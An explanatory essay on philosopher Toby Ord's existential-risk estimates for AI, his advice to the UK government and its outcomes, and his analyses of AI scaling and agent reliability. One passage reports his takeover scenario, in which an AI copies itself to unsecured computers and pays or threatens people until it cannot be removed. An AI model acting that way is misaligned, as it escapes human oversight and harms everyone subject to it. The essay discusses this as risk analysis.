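# Toby Ord: from the Future of Humanity Institute to advising governments on AI and existential risk

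## Who is Toby Ord, and why did he put the risk from AI at one in ten?

Toby Ord, born in Melbourne in 1979, is a philosopher at the University of Oxford who works on existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or otherwise permanently loses its long-term potential. He studied computer science and then philosophy in Melbourne between 1997 and 2002, and took two graduate degrees in philosophy at Oxford between 2003 and 2009, according to his faculty page. He then stayed on at Balliol College as a junior research fellow. His early work was on global poverty. He argued that aid has done a lot of good on average and could do much more if donors set better priorities. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, according to Ord's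 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*.

Ord was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from 2014 and a senior research fellow from 2019. An undated biography, the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Toby Ord*, lists a position there before 2014, alongside his Balliol post. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in November 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, and existential risk became its biggest topic. The university closed it on 16 April 2024, after what the institute described as growing administrative trouble with the Faculty of Philosophy. Ord is now a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and a board member of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Initiative's *Dr Toby Ord* page lists both posts without start dates.

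### Power without wisdom

Ord published *The Precipice* in March 2020, while at FHI. In it, he defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would count, and so would a permanent dystopia or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A disaster that killed most people would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt. Ord explained his unusual way of dating these events to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He dates a catastrophe to the point when nobody can avert the loss any more, even if the deaths come later. For an asteroid, that is the last day a deflection mission could have worked.

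Ord's argument starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards carried a 1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99 to the power 2,000, or about two in a billion. At 1 in 1,000 per century it would be about 14%, and at 1 in 10,000 about 82%. So natural risk must be low. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the upper limit at about 1 in 1,000 per century. His own estimate is a tenth of that, or 1 in 10,000.

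No such record exists for dangers of human making. People have had nuclear weapons only since 1945, which gives less than a century of evidence. Ord takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan the idea that humanity's power has grown exponentially, while its wisdom has grown falteringly if at all. By wisdom Ord means the ability to make good decisions about humanity's own future. He compares the species to an adolescent, strong enough to get into serious trouble and too impatient to think past the next few hours. He calls this period the Precipice, and he thinks it can last a few centuries at most, because nobody survives risks this large for long. At one in six per century, the odds of lasting four centuries are slightly worse than even. In 2020 he did not recommend slowing technology down. He told the Future of Life Institute that countries which held back would be overtaken by others, and that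 the few people who cared about the long term should work on better institutions.

Ord estimated the risk from each hazard over the next hundred years. He later reproduced the list in *Three lines of defence*, evidence to the UK Parliament, noting that these were "rough personal estimates" and that other experts would differ.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate, next 100 years |
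|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other damage to the environment | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Pandemics that nobody engineered | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks (asteroids, supervolcanoes and so on) | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

Unaligned AI here means a highly capable AI system whose goals conflict with those of the people it affects. The individual estimates fit Ord's total of one in six, or 16.7%, reasonably well. If the four largest risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 9/10 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50, or 82.4%, which leaves a 17.6% chance of catastrophe. Independence is a simplification, since a war between great powers could raise several of these risks at once, but with figures this rough it hardly matters.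 Without AI, the other three risks come to about 8.4%, so AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total.

### How he got to one in ten

Ord explained his estimate to Wiblin and colleagues. He saw about a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they do, he saw about an 80% chance that humanity comes through the transition still in charge of its future. Multiplying the remaining 20% by the 50% gives his estimate of 10%.

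Ord, whose first degree was in computer science, said the 50% figure matched both his own knowledge of the field and surveys of AI experts and of the public, which came out at around even odds. He thought anyone with a wildly different number should explain why.

Ord based the 20% chance of losing control on an argument that humans, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, control the future of life on Earth because of their unusual cognitive abilities. They reason, communicate, learn and work in teams across generations, and building something better at all this would give up the advantage that put them in charge. The people trying to align AI with human values were finding the problem extremely difficult and were not very hopeful, so Ord found it hard to defend better than an 80% chance of success. He did not claim much precision. He described the reasonable starting range for losing control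 as anywhere from 5% to 95%, which, multiplied by his 50%, gives 2.5% to 47.5%. Disagreement with the one in ten is therefore mostly disagreement with his judgement call about the 20%.

Ord also described how humans might lose control to an AI without any robots. Dictators have started as one person and come to command a large share of the world's military power by manipulating other people. An AI system on the internet could copy itself to millions of unsecured computers, then pay, threaten or entice people into acting for it. Ord imagined it building a criminal underworld until it had the power of a nation state, by which time removing it would be almost impossible. He did not think it would necessarily kill everyone. It might keep humans around for its own purposes, as the most interesting thing within reach. That would still be an existential catastrophe by his definition, so his 10%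 estimate covers more than extinction. The scenario also assumes that the AI is an agent, a system that pursues goals by acting in the world. He would worry much less if advanced AI only answered questions and nobody could or would turn it into an agent.

Ord's one-in-ten figure for AI already assumes that people respond to the danger. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his total of one in six is not a "business as usual" estimate, and that he would put the total at about one in three if humanity carried on mostly ignoring these risks. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which people will probably take out in time. He gave no separate business-as-usual number for AI, but his estimates for the individual risks add up to the one-in-six total, so the AI estimate must include the response as well. His figure for a world that did nothing about AI would presumably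 be well above 10%.

These are subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief, which can't be calculated from past frequencies because the event has never happened. Ord describes his as the average of a broad range of possible values. In the book he asks readers to trust only the order of magnitude, and allows that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means roughly 3% to 30%. He published numbers anyway because words like "serious" can mean anything from one in a million to one in ten, and he thought it almost irresponsible to leave readers guessing. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* adds a drawback he does not mention explicitly, that people may anchor on his figures too strongly.

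Ord is relaxed about disagreement within an order of magnitude. He said that if someone put the AI risk at 2%, it would not take much evidence to close the gap, and the right actions would be much the same. He is right about the evidence. Moving from 2% to 10% takes evidence about five times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not, which is weak by the standards of most sciences. But if so little evidence separates the two figures, there is also little reason to prefer one to the other.

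### The case against the number

Ord thinks the common approach of starting from a tiny probability and demanding proof of anything higher is a bad way to form a best guess. It may be socially useful in science, he says, because it guards against false positives. But if AI researchers give even odds to machines that surpass humans, he sees no reason to start near zero on whether humans then lose control. His interviewers objected that if ignorance alone justifies alarm, people should worry most about whatever they understand least. Ord agreed that alarm needs some positive reason, and for AI he pointed to the link between intelligence and power. This seems a good answer to anyone who says the risk is negligible, but it gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 20% to one of 5%.

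Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, also noticed that Ord's estimates are higher for risks with less precedent. They are low for natural pandemics, higher for engineered pandemics, and highest for AI. Ord largely accepted this. A track record pushes an estimate down, and AI has none, so a little new evidence could also change the AI estimate the most.

Koehler also questioned whether people would build something with a one-in-five chance of ruining everything, since they would surely stop if the danger were obvious. Ord replied that nuclear powers built arsenals capable of mutual destruction, and that some of their planners counted this as an advantage. He expected the arguments about AI to stay uncertain and people's estimates of the risk to vary. Those who went ahead would therefore tend to be the people with the lowest estimates, whatever the true risk was.

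The best available comparison of Ord's figures with other people's judgement is the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts, in fields such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons, and 80 "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They made forecasts, explained their reasons, and earned money for persuading others. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. For a lesser global catastrophe, the medians were 20% and 9%. The groups differed most over AI. A commenter on the announcement quotes the superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI as 0.38%.

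That is about a twenty-sixth of Ord's figure. Some of the gap arises because Ord counts futures in which people survive without control, and because his period runs about twenty years longer, but these differences are unlikely to explain all of it. The superforecasters evidently found the whole line of argument much less convincing than Ord does. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, the movement Ord co-founded, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts' higher numbers are not fully independent support for his.

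Some of the shorter-range questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given them 24.6%. The superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and it did so that July. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk, so these results give little help in choosing between 0.38% and 10% for the risk of extinction from AI.

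David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is the most persistent academic critic of estimates like Ord's. His blog series, which includes *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, argues that leading figures for existential risk are too high. He criticises Ord directly on climate and engineered pandemics, and has said that most experts are deeply sceptical of the 1 in 30 for pandemics. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that he had cited only a few groups of researchers for "most experts". Even if the risk from engineered pandemics were zero, the combined risk from the remaining three large rows would still be 14.7%, or about one in seven, mostly from AI. On AI, the series mainly addresses a different text, a report by Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking systems. Thorstad has also argued against the "singularity hypothesis", on which AI improves itself at an ever faster rate.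 Ord's two-step calculation does not depend on that hypothesis, because it needs machines to surpass humans at some point this century but not at any particular speed.

Another of Thorstad's arguments accepts the high numbers and questions what follows from them. His paper *High risk, low reward*, outlined in a forum post titled *Summary*, uses a model that Ord helped to develop. Suppose each century is worth *v* and carries the same risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds *fv*, whatever *r* is, so even abolishing the risk for a hundred years adds only the value of one extra century. If the risk stays high forever, there is not much future to save. Pessimism about risk therefore weakens the claim that reducing it matters more than anything else. Ord avoids this conclusion through his idea of the Precipice, which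 holds that the danger is temporary and that a humanity that gets through can bring the risk down and keep it down. Thorstad doubts that this will happen. Their disagreement affects how much to spend on the problem, but not the estimate of one in ten.

### What has changed since 2020

Ord returned to his estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave on 4 February 2024, ten weeks before FHI closed. He said climate risk had fallen because the worst emissions path now looked unlikely and scientists had narrowed the range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon. He thought nuclear risk had risen, with war in Ukraine, arms control agreements expiring and a collapse in funding for work on disarmament. He called the picture on pandemics and AI mixed. He gave no new numbers, saying the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had "moved that far".

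His account of AI had changed more than his estimate of the risk. In 2020 the leading systems were game-playing agents, trained to beat an opponent without any information about human values, and he based the threat in his book on them. Language models were not inherently agents, so that scenario no longer applied directly. They had also been trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong, so the remaining problem was getting them to be guided by it. He thought their abilities might level off near the human range, since humans wrote the text they learned from. But a commercial race began in 2023, when Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to challenge Google's search business, and he feared that large companies with less grasp of the risks would push the laboratories into reckless releases. He was glad that governments had begun to take notice.

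The reassurance about agents did not last. Ord had warned in the talk that people would probably build powerful agents out of language models, and by May 2025 he was analysing the success rates of such agents, according to the list of articles on Forethought's *Toby Ord* page.

Anyone who quotes Ord's one in ten in 2026 is using an estimate based on a much lower chance of AI surpassing humans than he now seems to assign. In *Broad Timelines* he gives a 90% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, will arrive within about a hundred years. Replacing the original 50% with 90% and keeping the 20% gives a risk of 18%. Ord has not published this figure, the two definitions of advanced AI differ a little, and he may have revised the 20% in either direction.

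By the standards of the 2026 debate, one in ten is moderate. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes a 30% chance that AI kills everyone within five years as a position that is not extreme in some circles. He does not hold it himself and says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view. That estimate differs from Ord's by more than the percentages suggest, because Ord's covers a century and includes outcomes that people survive. Even someone certain that machines will surpass humans within five years would put the risk at only 20% if they used Ord's estimate for that case.

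## What has Ord advised governments to do, and what came of it?

Ord was advising the UK government about AI more than five years before he published *The Precipice*. In November 2014 Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, published his first annual report, with contributions from several Oxford academics (Oxford Martin School, 2014). Ord and the philosopher Nick Beckstead wrote one chapter, which the Future of Humanity Institute announced as the work of two of its researchers. According to a note in the volume, its chapters are not government policy.

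In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014), Beckstead and Ord advised the government to study the risk from AI and include it in horizon scanning, its routine search for emerging threats. They distrusted the two pieces of evidence they had and concluded that nobody could rule the risk out. In a 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, those who replied gave about an 8% chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad". But only 29 had replied, and their expertise was in building AI systems, not in forecasting the effects on society. A panel of about 20 leading researchers had met in 2009 and doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines, but it gave no reasons and included nobody who was worried about the risk.

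They also explained why governments would tend to neglect the problem. Every country benefits when one reduces an existential risk, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. The costs of regulation fall on a few companies that will notice them, while the benefits go largely to people who are not yet born. In 2014 Ord and his co-author called these risks "low-probability", but when Ord next gave formal advice in Britain, he told Parliament that they "are not low in their probability".

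### Three lines of defence

The House of Lords appointed a committee on risk planning in October 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Ord sent it written evidence, dated 27 January 2021, which Parliament published as RSK0033. His account of the weaknesses in the government's planning drew on work by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The National Security Risk Assessment, the government's confidential list of threats, tended to leave out emerging and improbable ones. In the public version, the government had said that new infectious diseases might kill up to 100 people. Its pandemic plan was for influenza and did not mention a lockdown. Nobody had the job of checking whether departments' plans were adequate.

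Ord proposed three lines of defence, a model used in the private sector, especially finance, to separate the people who manage a risk from the people who check on them. Government departments would be the first line. Eight new units inside them, each with two to six civil servants, would handle AI, biological security, extreme climate change, defence and cybersecurity, the electricity grid, research, risk management and international work. The second line would be a Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks, who would have an office of 11 people including the adviser and be accountable for the whole system. The third would be a National Extreme Risks Institute, a legally independent body of 13 people that would audit the government's work and recommend changes. To protect the adviser from political pressure, Ord wanted them to report to the head of the institute as well as to the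 Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant.

He costed all this at £4.12 million a year, plus £4.14 million a year for the first projects. The AI unit would have had three staff in the business department and cost £260,000. That is about half the budget of the biological security unit, although Ord thought AI three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause an existential catastrophe. AI did better in the project budget, with £2.19 million, more than half of the total. The unit's main tasks were to be:

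- **Tracking AI progress.** Six experts in a new body, perhaps at the Alan Turing Institute, would measure what AI could do, who had the talent and computing power, and how the technology was affecting society (£570,000 a year).
- **Bringing in technical staff.** Sixteen AI specialists would take up posts across government, alongside a placement scheme modelled on TechCongress, which does this for the US Congress (£1.62 million a year).
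- **A pool of computing power.** Researchers working on AI safety or socially useful applications would get free or subsidised access. Ord argued that the cost of computing was driving academics into industry and skewing research towards aims like getting people to click on adverts. He left this item uncosted.

He also asked for public money for AI safety research, ideally through the research agency the government was then planning, modelled on ARPA, the American defence research agency. He wanted the government to commit to keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. He also wanted the Ministry of Defence to change its definition of an autonomous weapon, which was so strict that no weapon then in development could meet it.

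For AI, Ord asked the government to learn more, hire people and fund research, none of which would have restricted the companies building it. This was probably about as much as ministers would have considered at the time. In the same document, though, he proposed that firms selling synthetic DNA should have to screen orders for dangerous pathogens, and that the government should consider regulating the machines that make the DNA.

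Later in 2021 he reissued the plan through FHI as *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (Ord, 2021). The new version kept the structure and the cost but replaced the Deputy National Security Adviser with a Chief Risk Officer, who could make a named minister responsible for a particular risk.

### What the joint papers added

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) on 2 June 2021. The report, written by eleven people, includes the plan for a Chief Risk Officer along with recommendations on AI, biosecurity and research. The news site Axios, in *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021), called the report "spearheaded" by Ord, but the contributors named on the AI chapter are Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge, Jade Leung, then a policy adviser at OpenAI, and Markus Anderljung of FHI.

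Most of the AI recommendations from Ord and his colleagues repeat his January evidence. The biggest change is that they priced the pool of computing power at £35 million a year, more than four times the cost of the entire risk management plan. They also budgeted £200,000 a year for stress-testing computer and AI systems throughout their working lives, including by people paid to attack them. On nuclear weapons, they added that the UK should promise not to carry out cyber operations against the command systems of other countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also based less of their case on human-level AI, arguing that existing systems could already contribute to extreme risks through deliberate misuse, accidents, or the gradual concentration of power in a few companies and states.

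The last of the three papers, *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, 2022), came out on 7 February 2022, while ministers were preparing the strategy. On AI, it recommended only better tracking of progress and more technical expertise. Most of its new recommendations were international. It said the UK should persuade other countries to adopt the three lines of defence, hold annual meetings of the world's chief risk officers, and work with countries such as Australia, Japan and New Zealand towards a UN treaty on extreme risks.

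### What the government did

By then the House of Lords committee had published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (December 2021), which recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer, with the power to set standards and audit the country's preparations. This combines Ord's second line with much of his third. The committee may not have taken the idea from Ord, since it had 99 written submissions and 85 witnesses to draw on. In making the case for the office, it cites people such as the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the former minister Oliver Letwin, but not Ord. Chief risk officers are also common in large companies, so several people could easily have proposed one for government independently.

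The government replied on 17 March 2022 in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*. Ministers agreed with the principle of stronger accountability but put off any decision on the office or the Chief Risk Officer. They also agreed to assess some risks up to five years ahead instead of two. The committee had wanted five years as standard and fifteen for improbable risks, but the Cabinet Office thought estimates of malicious threats became too uncertain beyond two years. It also wrote that its own reviews had already identified many of the improvements, which is another reason not to credit them to Ord.

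In December 2022 the UK Government (2022) published a Resilience Framework, which confirmed the longer timescale and created a Head of Resilience. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience complained that the people who managed risks were still not separate enough from those who checked their work, and that the Framework did not mention a Chief Risk Officer. A year later the think tank was still asking for one, along with an independent institute. In July 2024 a new prime minister set up a ministerial committee on resilience, which gives the subject more political weight but is not independent of ministers.

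The government went much further on AI. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, it had already promised to take the long-term risk from unaligned AI seriously. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, which became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The institute tests leading models for dangerous abilities and hires technical staff from universities and AI companies. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security. The initial £100 million was about forty times the £2.45 million a year that Ord had requested for his AI unit and its projects. The release of ChatGPT between his request and the taskforce's creation probably did more to change ministers' minds than any policy paper.

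| What Ord proposed, alone or with others | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Government study of long-term AI risk (2014) | The AI Strategy acknowledged the risk in 2021, and the AI Safety Institute began studying it in 2023 | Adopted |
| Eight risk units in departments | The science and technology department set up a central team on AI risk; the full set of eight never appeared | Partly adopted |
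| Deputy National Security Adviser or Chief Risk Officer | The government created a Head of Resilience without the same independence | Not adopted |
| Independent institute to audit the government | Ministers kept to existing structures | Not adopted |
| Risk assessment well beyond two years | Up to five years, for some risks | Partly adopted |
| Tracking AI progress | The AI Security Institute does this | Adopted |
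| More technical AI staff | The AI Security Institute hired them, mostly for its own work | Adopted |
| Pool of computing power for safety and public benefit | The UK built public supercomputers for AI research in general | Partly adopted |
| Public money for AI safety research | The AI Security Institute and the new ARPA-style agency both fund it | Adopted |
| No AI in nuclear command systems | In 2022 the UK, US and France promised human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which still allows AI in supporting roles | Partly adopted |
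| New definition of autonomous weapons | The Ministry of Defence declined to adopt an official one | Not adopted |
| Meetings of chief risk officers and a UN treaty | Neither exists | Not adopted |

The government mostly did what Ord suggested on AI, though later and through a different institution, and mostly turned down his redesign of risk management. No official document discussed here credits him with any of these changes, but two politicians acknowledged the work in public. Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer quote Penny Mordaunt, the minister responsible for resilience in July 2021, as saying that the government needed to "follow and understand" the work of organisations like FHI. That September the prime minister, Boris Johnson, borrowed Ord's comparison of humanity to an adolescent, and named him, in a speech on climate change to the UN General Assembly. Jade Leung, who worked on the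 AI chapter of *Future Proof*, later became chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute. These examples show that people in government knew the work, but not that it changed a decision.

### International bodies and Google DeepMind

Ord's international advice is much harder to trace. His biography in *Future Proof* lists the United Nations, the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the World Economic Forum among the bodies he has advised. Other biographies add the OECD and the US National Intelligence Council. These lists do not give dates or subjects.

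Ord contributed a short piece, *Existential risks to humanity*, to the Human Development Report that the UN Development Programme issued in December 2020. His documented work for the World Health Organization was about health spending. He belonged to the group of ethicists and economists that produced *Making Fair Choices on the Path to Universal Health Coverage* (2014), which discusses which services countries should pay for first when they cannot afford everything. His advice to the World Bank was probably similar, since he was writing about the cost-effectiveness of health programmes in those years. The biographies are the only evidence that he advised the World Economic Forum, the OECD and the National Intelligence Council, and they are not enough to count any of the three as a government body that took his advice on AI.

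Ord has also advised Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to obey any strict rules on advanced AI. Readers of his policy papers should know about this interest, though it doesn't make his advice to governments wrong.

### Too much influence for a small network?

Critics have questioned whether a small group of researchers backed by a few wealthy donors should have this much access to government. Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, then at the Cambridge centre, made a version of this argument from inside the field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They wrote that an unrepresentative minority with unusual moral views dominated the study of existential risk, and that letting such a group define dangers that affect everyone was undemocratic.

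Ord's evidence to the Lords offers some concrete support for this objection. He wrote that "experts and philanthropists in the extreme risks community" could explore part-funding the new bodies. They had identified three possible sources, worth around £5 million, or about 60% of a year's cost, and the institute's proposed staff included a head of fundraising. About 20 people had expressed interest in leading or working in the bodies, and specialists at FHI and the Cambridge centre had prepared the list of first projects. If ministers had accepted the whole package, one small community could have written the initial programme, paid for much of it, and supplied the staff who audited the government's performance.

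The network also included two of the twelve members of the committee considering the evidence. Martin Rees had co-founded the Cambridge centre, and Des Browne was a visiting researcher there. Both endorsed *Future Proof* in June 2021, while the inquiry was still running. The committee's report has an appendix of members' declared interests, so this was not a secret, but the committee was not entirely an outside judge of the idea.

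One reply is that somebody has to pay for this work. Beckstead and Ord argued in 2014 that the main beneficiaries of lower existential risk are future people, who cannot vote or lobby. Companies with a commercial interest in AI have much more money to spend on persuading ministers than any charity does. Ord also made the offer of funding publicly, in a document on Parliament's website, and the government did not adopt the structure the money was meant to support. This is evidence against the idea that the network could get whatever it wanted.

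This is a good answer to the charge of excessive influence, at least up to 2022, but a weaker defence of the design. An auditor that depends on donors with strong views about which risks matter most will be under pressure to find that those risks need more attention, however honest its staff are. Ord may have seen this problem, because the summary of his later working paper leaves out the philanthropic offer, although the institute would still have been free to raise its own money. Funding the institute entirely from taxes would have removed most of the problem, at a cost of about £1 million a year.

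## What does Ord's work on AI scaling show, and has it held up?

In 2021 Ord asked the government for, among other things, a team to track AI progress. In January 2025 he began publishing this kind of work himself, in a series of essays on how much AI companies get for the computing power they buy. The essays mostly use fairly simple mathematics to reanalyse other people's published charts and data.

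### Three ways to spend computing power

A company first pre-trains a language model by having it guess each next word in a vast amount of text and adjusting its internal settings to make the right word slightly more likely. This produces a base model. The company then uses reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding the model for solving problems with checkable answers. RL also teaches the model to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The finished model uses further computing power, called inference compute, each time somebody runs it, and the amount grows with the length of the reasoning.

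In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2025, Ord compared pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to the hours the employee gets for each job. The company pays for most of the education only once but pays for the hours on every job. Ord reckoned that replacing a tenfold increase in pre-training with longer reasoning would make each use cost about ten times as much. Each new generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took very roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, so if the next two generations' worth of improvement came entirely from inference, work that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000.

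### The scaling paradox

Ord's first essay, *The Scaling Paradox* (January 2025), is about a formula that OpenAI researchers published in 2020. They had found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, which persuaded several leading figures in the field that bigger models were the way forward. Ord pointed out that the error falls slowly. It is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so halving it takes 2 to the power 20, or about a million, times as much compute.

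Ord told 80,000 Hours that GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. By the formula, that lowers the error by only 19%, yet users found GPT-4 far better. Ord explains this paradox by saying that companies could afford to spend far more than any university department, and that small reductions in error turned out to matter a lot. He also said it was unclear whether the error score measures anything fundamental. The formula therefore shows that progress by this route is expensive, but it is little help in predicting how useful the next model will be.

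In a second essay that January, Ord warned about charts on which each step along the horizontal axis means ten times as much compute. A straight line on such a chart looks like steady progress, but the compute required is growing exponentially. OpenAI had announced that a preview of its o3 model could solve about 80% of a set of visual puzzles, compared with about 20% for the earlier o1. Ord noticed that o3 had used roughly a thousand times as much compute, and that its results were consistent with the trend for o1. He said his ten-year-old could solve one of the puzzles in a couple of minutes, whereas o3 made 1,024 separate attempts at each, together about as long as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and gave the most common answer.

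### Better models or longer answers?

Ord argued that most of the recent improvement in reasoning models came from letting them write more. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety disagreed because he thought reinforcement learning (RL) made models much better even when they wrote the same amount. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI also disagreed. He thought the growth in length was a one-off and that further gains would come from more RL.

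Ord tested this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) by comparing Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with what he presumed was its base model. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the length of its answers and drew a trend line. The gap between the base model's score and the line at the same answer length is the gain from RL. The line's rise from that point to its top is the gain from longer reasoning.

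| Test | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The shares in the last column are from Ord (2025), a Bluesky thread. On MATH, the longest chains of reasoning were about 30 times as long as the base model's answers, so each use cost about 30 times as much.

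This evidence comes from one pair of models from one company, and Ord had to guess which base model Anthropic used. If Anthropic also changed something else between the two, his estimate of the gain from RL includes that effect. The 28 points on MATH required both RL and longer reasoning, because a base model that hasn't learned through RL to use long reasoning would gain little from 30 times the length. Ord assigns the points to inference because someone has to pay for them at every use. That is the right way to estimate what AI will cost to run, but it is a poor guide to what would have happened without RL. Companies can also train the next model on the best of the long answers so that it reaches them in fewer words, which would make some of the running cost temporary.

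### Why RL stops being cheap

Later that month, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) compared the returns from RL training and inference. Raising a model's score on a benchmark from 20% to 80% took about 100 times the inference compute, or about 10,000 times the RL compute. On these figures, a gain that takes N times the inference compute would take N² times the RL compute.

Companies could put up with this rate because they started from so little RL. Multiplying a tiny part of the budget by ten hardly changes the total, but this stops being true as RL catches up with pre-training:

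| RL compute at the start, relative to pre-training | Effect on total training compute of ten times more RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | × 1.09 |
| 10% | × 1.8 |
| Equal | × 5.5 |
| Ten times as much | × 9.2 |

The arithmetic is sound, and the only uncertainty is where the companies were in the table. In an undated comment in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, Ord wrote that he thought RL could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and that companies could afford roughly another tenfold after that. Together, these make about a hundredfold increase, which by his exchange rate has about the same effect as a tenfold increase in inference. He expected "a bit of slowdown this year, though not necessarily much".

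He added that RL works best where a computer can check the answer and companies care enough to train for it, so benchmark scores now exaggerate how good models are at everything else. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers some support, finding that progress had sped up on three of its four measures. The best fit was a jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as for other models. Those three measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, a set of unusual coding tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

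### How long can an agent keep going?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time. Its researchers run an agent on many tasks and define each task's length as their estimate of how long it takes a skilled person. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the method's developers, gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

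In May 2025 Ord proposed a simple model of these results. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its success rate then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, so an agent that succeeds half the time at one hour succeeds 25% of the time at two hours and 12.5% at three. High reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. The same agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of less than a minute.

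Gus Hamilton later reanalysed the question and found that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Ord published a correction in February 2026. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which adds a "shape" number to the half-life model. A shape of 1 gives Ord's constant failure rate, and anything lower means that the danger is concentrated near the start. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the two versions compare as follows:

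| Task length | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% |

The correction matters most for long tasks, where the original model was much too pessimistic if the shape is about 0.6. It also lowers the 80% horizon from 19 minutes to about 9, so agents look less reliable on short tasks. The average failure rate could fall without agents getting better as they work through a task. If some tasks suit an agent and others don't, the unsuitable ones will produce most of the early failures, and the average rate will fall even if the rate within each task is constant.

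In December 2025 Ord examined what AI agents cost for each hour of human work they complete. He concluded that these costs were rising and that some models were already close to the cost of a person. He warned about the quality of the price data, so his conclusions are preliminary. He had also told 80,000 Hours that he did not expect high costs to last forever, because computing reliably gets cheaper.

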